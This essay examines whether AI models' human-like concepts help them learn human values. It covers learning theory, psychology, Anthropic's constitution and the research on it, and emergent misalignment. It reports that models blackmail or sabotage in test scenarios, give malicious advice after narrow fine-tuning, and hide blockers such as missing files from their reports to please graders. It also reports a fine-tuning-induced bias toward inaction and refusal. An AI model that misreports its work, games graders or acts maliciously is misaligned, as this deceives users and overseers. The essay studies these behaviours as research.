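In *The Pointers Problem*, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth describes a difficulty that would remain even if people always reasoned well. People mostly care about things they infer, such as other people's happiness, rather than the light and sound that reach their senses. But they want those people to actually be happy, not just seem happy. A system that serves them must therefore find whatever in the world, or in its own model of it, corresponds to their concept of happiness.

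Suppose an AI system learns people's values by asking them to rank pictures of possible worlds. One world contains a remote genocide that none of the pictures show. People will rank that world about as highly as one without the genocide. They will rank worlds where mass graves appear in the news low, so the system may learn that people want genocides to stay out of the news.

Some concepts are easier to match than others. Wentworth expects that even an alien could recognise trees as a repeating pattern, because studying one tree reveals something about others. But someone may care about the happiness of ghosts, a concept that may refer to nothing in the world. People's choices also reveal little about how much they care about strangers those choices will never affect. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, De Font-Reaulx uses the term "value generalization problem"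 for the task of predicting the rest of people's values from the limited sample their choices reveal.

Shared concepts solve only part of the pointers problem. A model may represent happiness much as people do, but its developers still have to get it to pursue happiness rather than, say, smiling faces. Language gives them a convenient way to try this, because the model has already learned to connect the word "happiness" with much of what people know about it.

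### How many examples does a learner need?

If a model already has concepts such as harm, consent and promise, its developers only have to indicate which one they mean with a description or some examples, rather than build the concept from nothing. A standard result in learning theory gives an idea of how many examples would be enough.

Let H be the set of concepts the model might consider, and |H| the number of them. The model sees m cases that people have correctly labelled, such as "consent" or "no consent", and chooses a concept that fits them all. If a concept is wrong in more than a fraction ε of cases, the chance that it fits all m examples by luck is at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is less than e^(−εm). The chance that at least one such concept in H survives is therefore less than |H|e^(−εm). To keep this below δ, it is enough to have

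m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

Let ε and δ both be 0.05, so that the model has at least a 95% chance of choosing a concept that is right in at least 95% of new cases. For this guarantee, it needs 199 examples if there are a thousand candidate concepts and 475 if there are a billion, so a million times as many candidates require less than two and a half times as many examples.

The order in which the model considers the candidates can matter more than how many there are. Suppose it gives the concepts weights that add up to 1 and chooses the highest-weighted concept that fits the examples. If the right concept has weight w, ln(1/w) replaces ln|H| in the formula. A weight of one tenth reduces the requirement to 106 examples, even with a billion candidates, while a weight of one in a trillion raises it to 613. Human text might help mainly by giving more weight to the distinctions people make.

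The guarantee holds only if the right concept is among the candidates. A model that can represent "did not object" but not "consented" will not learn consent from any number of examples. The new cases must also come from the same mix as the examples. If all the examples involve adults signing ordinary contracts, the guarantee does not cover a frightened patient in a hospital. Several concepts may fit every contract but give different answers about the patient, so the model's answer will depend on which concept it learns.

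The labels can also be wrong. The concept "what the raters called harmful" always fits the labels perfectly, so if the raters make mistakes, it fits better than "harmful" does. In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth describes how training might succeed anyway. A system that already has a good model of human values could use it to predict the labels, without ever learning to model the raters instead, which would be slightly more accurate. The labels would have to be good enough to point to human values, but too noisy to reveal the raters' particular mistakes. Wentworth thinks that such a middle ground may not exist, and gives this route a 10 to 20% chance of working even if the system has a simple internal representation of human values.

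### Learning from a few pictures

There is some experimental evidence that more human-like models learn from fewer examples. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, compared 491 image-recognition models with more than 425,000 human judgements of how similar pictures are. They then gave each model 1 to 80 examples of each of 100 types of object and tested how well it classified new pictures.

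The most human-like models learned best. But the least human-like models did better than those in the middle, so the results formed a U shape. Sucholutsky and Griffiths had predicted this from a simple model of teaching. A teacher describes a new object by saying which of two familiar objects it resembles more. If the student disagrees with the teacher about such comparisons at a rate e, each answer carries

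1 + e log₂ e + (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) bits

This is 1 bit when they always agree, 0.53 bits when they disagree a tenth of the time, and 0 when they disagree half the time. It is 1 bit again when they always disagree, because the student can reverse every answer.

This may not be the right explanation for the least human-like models. It would require them to disagree with people more than half the time, which seems unlikely for networks trained to recognise everyday objects. They may instead organise pictures in a different way that also works well. For example, every model in the BEiT family was very unlike people but good at learning from few examples. Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that human-likeness is often sufficient for efficient learning but not necessary.

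The effect was moderate. Alignment with people predicted about 20% of the variation in how well models learned from one example of each type, once the researchers allowed for the U shape. It predicted less of the variation in how well models learned to recognise clothing, and even less for handwritten digits, which look nothing like the pictures people had judged.

These models also differed in design and size, so something else could have made the best ones both human-like and quick to learn. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) describes a better test, in which researchers fine-tuned models to be more human-like and compared how well each one learned before and after. The paper reports that moving a model's representations towards human ones can improve learning from few examples more than methods designed for that purpose. But these models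 were learning to recognise pictures, which is very different from learning values.

### Learning which actions people approve of

*Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) tested values directly. The researchers wrote descriptions of 50 actions, such as paying for coffee, stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper and refusing to pay for a taxi ride. Two hundred people judged how similar the actions were, and another 200 rated them from 0 to 100 for morality, honesty, fairness or one of seven other qualities.

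A simple learning program then tried to choose highly rated actions. On each of 1,000 turns, it chose from ten actions and received a score based on people's ratings. One of about 20 language models determined which actions the program treated as similar, and the program could not change this. In the second half of the test, it chose among 25 actions it had not seen before and received no further training.

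A simplified example with invented numbers shows why similarity matters. Suppose the program has learned that stealing the quarter scores 10 and paying for coffee scores 60. It estimates the score of a new action by averaging these scores, weighted by similarity. One model might give refusing to pay the taxi a similarity of 0.9 to stealing the quarter and 0.3 to paying for coffee, so the estimate is (0.9 × 10 + 0.3 × 60) / 1.2 = 22.5. Another model might reverse these similarities because taxis and coffee are both everyday services. The estimate is then 47.5, and the program is more likely to cheat the driver.

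Programs that used more human-like similarities generally did better. On the unseen actions, the correlation between human-likeness and average score was 0.63 for morality, 0.53 for compassion, 0.41 for honesty and 0.35 for fairness. But human-likeness did not help with the difficulty of unseen actions. Wynn and colleagues suspect this is because people differ so much in what they find difficult.

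Better language models might be both more human-like and more useful, without the first causing the second. To check this, the researchers gradually moved each model's similarities towards the human ones, and performance improved for every model. That is good evidence that the similarities themselves made the difference. But people may have judged two actions to be similar partly because both were wrong, in which case the human similarities already contained some of the moral judgements the program was supposed to learn.

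In a related simulation, the researchers scrambled some of the similarities. Once they had scrambled enough of them, the program did worse than one that ignored similarity and learned about each action separately. A partly human-like set of concepts can therefore be worse than none, because the learner applies what it knows to the wrong cases.

Wynn and colleagues also gave the task in words to nine chat models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3. Human-likeness had a correlation of only 0.1 with the average score. Most of the models averaged less than one immoral choice per run, probably because they had already learned in post-training what people approve of. The leading models of 2026 would presumably do at least as well. A useful test for them would need values they could not already have learned, such as the customs of an invented society or the priorities of one unusual person. It should also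 include raters from outside the United States, where all of Wynn's raters lived.

### Concepts that come from the world

Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that the structure of the world leads very different learners to some of the same concepts, with or without human language.

The argument starts from the fact that most details of an object have little predictable effect on anything far away. The exact position of every molecule in a tree makes almost no predictable difference to someone across the field, because moving air between them swamps any effect. The tree's height and species still matter, and knowing about one oak helps to predict what others are like. A learner with limited memory should therefore keep information like this and discard the rest. Wentworth points out that many neural networks do develop a simple internal signal for trees, although nobody designed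 them to.

In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth gave a 70% chance that a wide range of systems trained to make predictions would develop a simple representation of human values. Wentworth later clarified that the claim was mainly about the things people value, such as other people and trees. The claim may not hold for values themselves. A system can hardly predict human behaviour without a concept of a person, but it may not need a compact summary of everything people care about.

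This hypothesis and the view that human concepts come mainly from language make different predictions about a system trained on little human text, such as a robot that learns from video and its own actions.

| | If concepts come mainly from language | If concepts come mainly from the world |
|---|---|---|
| Trees, bodies, injuries | The robot learns rough versions based on appearance and use | It learns versions close to ours |
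| Promises, consent, debts | It mostly lacks them | It develops them if it has to predict how people treat one another |
| Learning human values | It first needs language, or far more examples | It mainly needs to know which of its concepts people mean |

Promises seem to depend on language. But a promise made in March can explain why someone crosses a city in June, and a natural abstraction should capture distant effects like this. A robot that watched people for long enough might therefore develop something like the concept, even if it did not understand what they said. Tenenbaum's view suggests instead that a robot with built-in models of objects and goals would quickly understand that people want things, but might still have to learn their conventions from them.

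Existing comparisons partly support each side. Vision and language models represent broad categories similarly, as the natural abstraction hypothesis predicts, but are much less alike in how they relate things within a category. Value learning may depend on that finer detail. For example, a system that doesn't distinguish consent from reluctant agreement could do serious harm even if it has the right broad category.

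### Explaining values in ordinary language

AI developers already rely on the concepts that models acquire from text. Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic previously trained its model Claude with a list of principles, such as choosing the response that is least racist or sexist. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new document that explains why it wants Claude to behave in certain ways. Mor, Abend and colleagues describe the 84-page document as an attempt to instil values by discussing the reasons for them (*Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*).

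Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) generally favours judgement over strict rules, partly on the grounds that people trust experienced professionals to use their judgement instead of a checklist. By good values it means care and ethical motivation, along with the practical wisdom to apply them, rather than a fixed list of correct answers. Anthropic wants Claude to understand its situation well enough to work out any rules itself and to act well in cases the rules don't cover. The document still contains some absolute prohibitions, which it also tries to explain.

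This method would be useless for a system that didn't know what "care" meant. The older principles also required inherited concepts, because a model can't choose the least racist answer without a concept of racism. But an explanation requires more of them, because to apply the reason for a rule to a new case, the model has to understand what the rule protects and recognise when something else threatens it.

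Anthropic's researchers have some evidence that training examples improve a model's behavior more when they include reasons. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested models in fictional situations where they could achieve a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of the tests. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in similar situations reduced the rate only to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

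A very different set of examples worked equally well with only 3 million tokens, compared with about 85 million for the set of temptations. In the smaller set, a person faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice, so the model never saw an AI resist temptation. The model trained on advice also did better in a broader test of its behaviour. Most of the improvement came from having Claude rewrite each answer to fit the constitution. Without that step, the model misbehaved in 19% of the tests.

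Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. In further experiments, the benefits of training on such documents lasted through reinforcement learning.

These results suggest that a model can apply reasons to situations very different from those it trained on, as we would expect if it already had the relevant concepts. They are among the few results of this kind from recent models. But Anthropic tested its own method on its own models, mostly the smaller ones, and the scenarios cover only a few kinds of misconduct. Broad generalisation can also be harmful, since training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour sometimes makes it behave badly in other situations.

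### Reasons or rules?

Kutasov and colleagues compared examples that gave reasons with examples that mostly did not. They did not compare explanations with a list of rules, so their experiment does not settle whether Anthropic was right to move away from such a list. The examples with reasons may also have been better in other ways. The researchers produced them by giving the assistant extra instructions, such as to be honest and to let humans make the final decisions, which could have made its answers clearer or more careful.

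A direct test would teach the same rules to three copies of the same model. The first would get only the rules and examples of following them. The second would also get the reasons for the rules, and the third would get the same amount of extra text, but with reasons that did not fit the rules. The third copy is important because any long discussion of ethics might improve a model's behaviour. If the true reasons matter, the second copy should do better than the other two.

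The tests should include cases where following the wording of a rule would defeat its purpose. Suppose a rule forbids sharing a patient's records, and an unconscious patient's doctor urgently needs to know about an allergy. A model that has learned that the rule is meant to protect the patient should tell the doctor. It should also refuse an employer who invents an equally urgent story. Both cases need testing because a model that reasons about a rule's purpose may also be easier to persuade to break the rule. Another advantage of rules is that an outsider can check whether a model followed one more easily than whether it served the rule's purpose.

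Researchers could also repeat the experiment with models pretrained on different amounts of human text. If explanations work by drawing on inherited concepts, they should be much less effective for models pretrained on little text, while simple rules with plenty of examples should lose less of their effect.

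## Can a model understand human values without adopting them?

Explaining to a model why honesty matters will make it more honest only if it acts on what it understands. A good con artist understands honesty well and knows what makes people trust a stranger, but uses that knowledge to cheat them.

Having the concept of a value, judging by it and being moved by it are different. People have the concept of cruelty if they can tell cruel acts from kind or merely clumsy ones. They judge by it if they conclude that an act would be wrong because it is cruel. They are moved by it if they then avoid the act, even when they could gain from it. We can test the first two by asking questions, but testing the third requires watching what people do. For a language model, being moved by a value means having a stable tendency to act on it, whether or not the model feels anything.

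### Offenders who know right from wrong

Psychopathy is a personality disorder marked by shallow emotions, little guilt and disregard for others. Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010), in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, compared 14 Dutch offenders with psychopathy, 23 other offenders and 35 healthy men. Each man said what he would do in 21 dilemmas. Seven involved impersonal harm, such as flipping a switch so that a runaway trolley kills one person instead of five. The other 14 involved personal harm, such as pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley.

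All three groups were more willing to do impersonal harm than personal harm, and they did not differ significantly on either kind of dilemma. A stress test significantly raised the stress hormone cortisol in two of the groups, but not in the men with psychopathy. Cima and colleagues conclude that people can make these judgements without normal emotional responses, and that psychopaths understand right and wrong but do not care.

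The evidence is weaker than that conclusion. With only 14 men in the main group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. On four of the 11 dilemmas in which harming one person would help others, the men with psychopathy approved of the harm 20 to 40% more often, but answers varied too much for the difference to be statistically significant. Cima and colleagues discuss other studies, which found that psychopaths see less difference between breaking a convention, such as wearing pyjamas to a restaurant, and harming someone, such as hitting a waiter. They reply that those studies used stories written for children.

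Cima's team also asked "Would you do it?", which is about choice rather than right and wrong. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* distinguishes the two. If the result in its title is correct, Cima's question should have revealed a difference. *High levels* also lists three studies in which psychopathy was associated with a greater willingness to sacrifice one person for many, and four in which it was not.

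Larger reviews suggest that any deficit in psychopaths' moral judgement is small. Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) note that studies of explicit moral judgement had found no consistent deficit, and *Rational, emotional, or both?* cites a meta-analysis that found only a small link between psychopathic traits and unusual judgements. But people may reach the same verdict in different ways. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* describes brain scans in which people low in psychopathy relied more on areas involved in emotion, while people high in psychopathy seemed to rely on abstract reasoning and general knowledge. A language model has plenty of general knowledge about morality, so we can learn little about how it will behave from its correct answers to moral questions.

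*Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study of psychopathy that asked some people whether they found an action acceptable themselves, and others whether society would. If people high in psychopathy differed only in what they know about society's standards, psychopathy should have been linked equally to both sets of answers. The results suggested that they differ partly in that knowledge and partly in their own standards, so it is too simple to say that they know but don't care. In people, understanding and motivation can therefore be largely separate, but probably not completely.

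### Did human values come from language?

The emotional responses that seem weaker in psychopathy may be much older than language. If so, a model trained on text would be learning about values that motivate people through emotions that predate language.

The best-known evidence from infants comes from a puppet show that Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom described in 2007. A wooden shape with eyes tried to climb a hill. One character pushed it up, and another pushed it back down. When the researchers offered both characters to infants of six and ten months, nearly all of them reached for the helper. This suggested that even before people can speak, they prefer those who help others.

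*Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, a replication by dozens of laboratories, found that infants chose the helper about as often as the hinderer. The researchers conclude that a preference for helpers is weaker than earlier studies suggested, develops later or does not exist. PsyPost's *Are babies moral blank slates?* notes that some earlier replications had succeeded and that this one used a video instead of a live puppet show. The use of video could explain the different result, but a preference that disappears when infants watch a video is not strong evidence of an inborn moral sense.

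The evidence from other primates is also mixed. In 2003, Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal reported that capuchin monkeys often refused a piece of cucumber after seeing another monkey get a grape for the same task. Later analyses of many such experiments have cast doubt on the popular interpretation that the monkeys were showing a sense of fairness. Krupenye and Brian Hare found that bonobos tended to prefer a character that had hindered another to one that had helped. Spontaneous helping is easier to demonstrate. In 2006, Felix Warneken and Tomasello found that 18-month-old toddlers, who can say very little, would hand an adult a dropped object that the adult could not reach. Young chimpanzees sometimes did so too.

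There is reasonable evidence that some concern for others comes before language, but much less evidence that infants or apes judge how third parties treat one another. Mammals also feed and protect their young, babies want their mothers, and minding being hurt doesn't require language. Many other values could hardly exist without language, such as wanting a fair trial or medical confidentiality. Language probably did not create human concern for others, but it lets people extend that concern to strangers and work out how they should act on it.

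### Can training supply what text leaves out?

A sceptic can build on this by arguing that a child who hits another child usually feels bad when the victim cries, but a model can learn to predict a novel's description of that feeling without acquiring it. To continue a story about an interrogation, the model must predict what both the torturer and the prisoner would say next, and it can do this equally well for both without taking either side. On this view, a model learns from text what people value, but the text gives it no more reason to protect those values than to exploit them.

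The best reply is that post-training can produce dispositions, just as evolution can. If a model reliably refuses to deceive people, even in situations unlike those it trained on, it may not matter that it has never felt guilty. Kutasov and colleagues' results suggest that such training can generalise, since a model trained to give advice about ethical dilemmas became much less likely to blackmail anyone. Similarly, OpenAI has reported, in posts that Sulat collects, that a model trained to behave well only in conversations about health also did better on tests of deception in other areas.

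A model might behave well only because it has learned to do what graders approve of, and it could then behave badly when no grader can see what it is doing. A model that generalises widely from its training can also generalise the wrong lesson.

### Bad advice and bad character

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model a little further) on answers to about 6,000 coding requests. The answers contained security flaws and no warning about them. The model then began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, sometimes including the claim that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

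Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When a user needed money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme or printing counterfeit money. Training on good advice about the same subjects had no such effect. Models became equally bad whether or not they had already had safety training.

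In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on four models whose parameters anyone can download. They trained each model on 5,400 subtly harmful answers about one subject, then asked it eight open-ended questions 30 times each. The table gives the share of answers that another model judged misaligned.

| Model | Harmful medical advice | Harmful legal advice | Harmful security advice |
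|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23% | 24% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21% | 21% | 27% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 28% | 17% | 19% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 35% | 25% | 27% |

After training on harmless answers about the same subjects, no model gave misaligned answers more than 0.5% of the time.

One interpretation is that the models have a concept of bad character that resembles ours. If we found out that a programmer had planted security holes on purpose, we would also trust that person less with money or medical advice. The models seem to have made a similar connection, since there is nothing about slavery or bank robbery in an insecure program. Wang and colleagues have further evidence from reinforcement learning. Their reasoning model saw no examples of a malicious assistant and received only a score for each answer, with higher scores for bad advice. It still became broadly malicious, and in its written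 reasoning it sometimes took on a "bad boy" persona. A score contains so little information that the model must have filled in the rest of the character from what it had already learned. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that a model's internal activity before the narrow training partly predicts which questions it will later answer badly.

A less comfortable interpretation is that having the concept doesn't make a model any safer, because the same concept can make its behaviour better or worse. Wang and colleagues looked for the concept inside GPT-4o with the method Anthropic used to find the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Out of 2.1 million features, they identified ten that strongly controlled the bad behaviour. They called the most powerful one the "toxic persona". Amplifying it made the original GPT-4o malicious, and suppressing it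 made the fine-tuned models less malicious.

Vetter and colleagues found similar features in the open models. Amplifying one of them in Gemma 3 made 62% of its answers misaligned, far more than any of the harmful training had. Randomly chosen features had almost no effect. Adjusting single features also reduced the share of misaligned answers to about 1% in some misaligned models.

These interpretations are compatible. A model can learn from human writing what a bad person is like, and that knowledge makes it easy to teach the model to behave like one or to avoid doing so. This is a problem for the hope that shared concepts lead to shared values, because those concepts may make good conduct easier to teach but seem to make bad conduct easier to teach too.

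The models' concept of bad character may also be a caricature, because real people are less consistent. In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May tested thousands of American schoolchildren and found that those who cheated in one situation were often honest in another. Villains in fiction often commit both petty and enormous crimes, but few mechanics who give bad advice about brakes seek world domination. When Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text that activated the harmful features, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. They also found that no single feature controls bad character. Only a fifth of the features they selected for testing caused misalignment, and in two of the models the feature that caused the most misalignment did not reliably reverse it.

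Wang and colleagues used about 200 harmless examples to completely suppress the misalignment that insecure code had caused. This is a reason to doubt that the models had adopted values in the way people do. Few adults would become malicious after reading 6,000 bad answers, or recover after reading 200 good ones. OpenAI's posts mention preliminary evidence that training in good behaviour can make a model more resistant to harmful fine-tuning. If that holds up, developers may be able to make good dispositions last longer.

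### How models' moral judgements differ from people's

Developers mostly train models to behave well, but the models' judgements still differ from people's in less dramatic ways. In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (2025), Cheung, Maier and Lieder gave 22 realistic dilemmas to several models, including GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3, and to a representative US sample of 285 people. In dilemmas where a person could gain at a group's expense, the models were more altruistic than the people. In moral dilemmas, the models had a stronger omission bias, which is a preference for doing nothing even when acting would have better results.

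A second study, with 490 people, found that most of the models, though not GPT-4o, also tended to answer "no", while people did not. Asked about a friend whose husband is having an affair, a model with this bias might answer "no" to both "Should I tell her?" and "Should I keep it from her?", although one of the two has to happen. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that both biases also appeared in more natural dilemmas, where people showed neither.

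A model that had absorbed human values from text should not contradict itself more than people do. Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without fine-tuning for chat, and traced the biases mainly to the fine-tuning. Developers may have rewarded caution so often that the models learned to prefer "no" and inaction in general. The altruism is harder to assess, because people praise generosity more often than they practise it, and a model that learns from what they write and approve of might well be more generous than they are.

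Xu, Zhu and Yan tested nine models in 50,400 trials of dilemmas about people with different protected attributes (characteristics covered by discrimination law). Every model favoured some groups over others, but the favoured groups varied by model and dilemma. Most large models learn from broadly similar text, so such differences probably come partly from choices developers made later.

GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3 are now several generations old, and training methods have changed a great deal since. The omission bias may be smaller in the leading models of late 2026, or may have reversed, now that developers train models to complete long tasks without asking for help.

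### Leaving out the missing file

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the two new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention what had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception". Owen (2026), in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, repeats a report that GPT-6.2 Astra was twice as likely to hide coding failures, but does not say which model it was compared with.

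A model that solves very hard problems presumably knows that users want to hear about a missing file. If so, Astra knew what users wanted but did not act on it. But Mowshowitz thinks Astra has great difficulty working out what users want, in which case it may not have realised that the file mattered. Mowshowitz also finds it very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader would value. If graders give higher scores to reports of finished work, training will favour reports that leave out obstacles.

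OpenAI substantially reduced the omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent. This suggests that the models can report obstacles when told to, so inability does not explain most of the omissions. To test whether a model fails to recognise that its reports are misleading or lacks the motivation to correct them, researchers could show it one of its own reports in a new conversation and ask whether the report would mislead the user. A model that recognised the problem but kept writing such reports would resemble Cima's description of psychopaths. The resemblance would be only in the gap between judgement and conduct, because nothing in these tests suggests that the models are callous or want to harm anyone.

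### Cruelty and disagreement in human text

Human writing contains propaganda, threats and instructions for torture as well as moral ideals. A model that learns to predict all of it will learn how to be cruel. Vetter and colleagues' villains show that this knowledge can affect a model's behavior.

One reply is that a model needs to understand cruelty in order to avoid it, and that people usually write about cruelty to condemn it. Removing every villain from the training text would also remove most of what people have written about resisting them. Reading about cruelty also seems less harmful than practising it. Vetter and colleagues found that fine-tuning models directly on human-written documents about villains did not reliably make them misaligned, but fine-tuning on the same content did when another model had turned it into requests and answers. Wang and colleagues also found that data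 written by people rarely caused broad misalignment. The form of the training may therefore matter more than the subject, perhaps because a model learns to be a villain by practising a villain's answers, whereas reading about villains only teaches it what they are like. However, these experiments used relatively little text and do not show what happens when a model reads billions of cruel words in pretraining.

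Disagreement is a harder problem, because removing the worst text does not solve it. Thoughtful people disagree about eating meat, abortion and assisted dying. A model cannot avoid the problem by adopting the majority opinion on every question, since those opinions may contradict each other. Suppose three people agree that the law should allow assisted dying only if adults have a right to choose it and doctors can tell whether the choice is free.

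| | Adults have the right | Doctors can tell | The law should allow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cara | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each person is consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions and rejects what follows from them. In 2002, the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that the same problem affects every way of combining opinions that meets a few modest-sounding requirements, such as treating everyone's opinion equally.

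People have also written a great deal about how to live with disagreement, and this may be the best answer to the objection. They vote, compromise, appeal to courts and leave some decisions to the person concerned. A model could learn these practices too. If a patient asked about assisted dying, it could explain the arguments fairly and say what the local law allows, without deciding whether the practice is right. This would work for much everyday advice, but people also disagree about which decisions belong to the individual, and that disagreement is a large part of the dispute about abortion. A model will also learn these practices mostly from the cultures that write the most. The text doesn't determine which practice the model should follow, so developers or governments eventually have to decide.

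### Situations nobody has faced

Even a value that everyone shares may give no clear answer in a new situation. Suppose we could copy a person's mind exactly. If you had promised to look after that person, would you owe the same care to the copy? If the person had agreed to a risky experiment before the copying, would the copy have agreed to it too? People developed the concepts of promise and consent when minds could not be copied. A model could understand these concepts as well as anyone and still be unable to answer these questions, because the concepts may not determine an answer.

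People have dealt with such problems before. For most of history, people counted as dead once their heart and breathing had stopped for good. In the 1950s, ventilators began to keep hearts beating in patients whose brains had permanently stopped working, and under the old concept it was unclear whether these patients were dead. In 1968, a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed counting them as dead, and many countries came to accept this. Doctors, lawyers and families reached that view by asking what depends on whether someone is dead, such as when to stop treatment and when a surgeon may remove organs. A model that has learned what people use a concept for could reason in the same way, and might identify consequences that a committee would miss.

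Brain death remained controversial in Japan for decades, although Japanese and American doctors had the same medical facts and had always agreed about ordinary deaths. So two groups can agree on how a concept applies in every familiar case but extend it differently to new ones, without either making a mistake. A model might extend our concepts in a third way that fits everything we have written but that most of us would reject. It could reduce this risk by recognising when a case is new and asking people to decide. Someone would still have to choose which people to ask, and some decisions would have to be made before they could answer.
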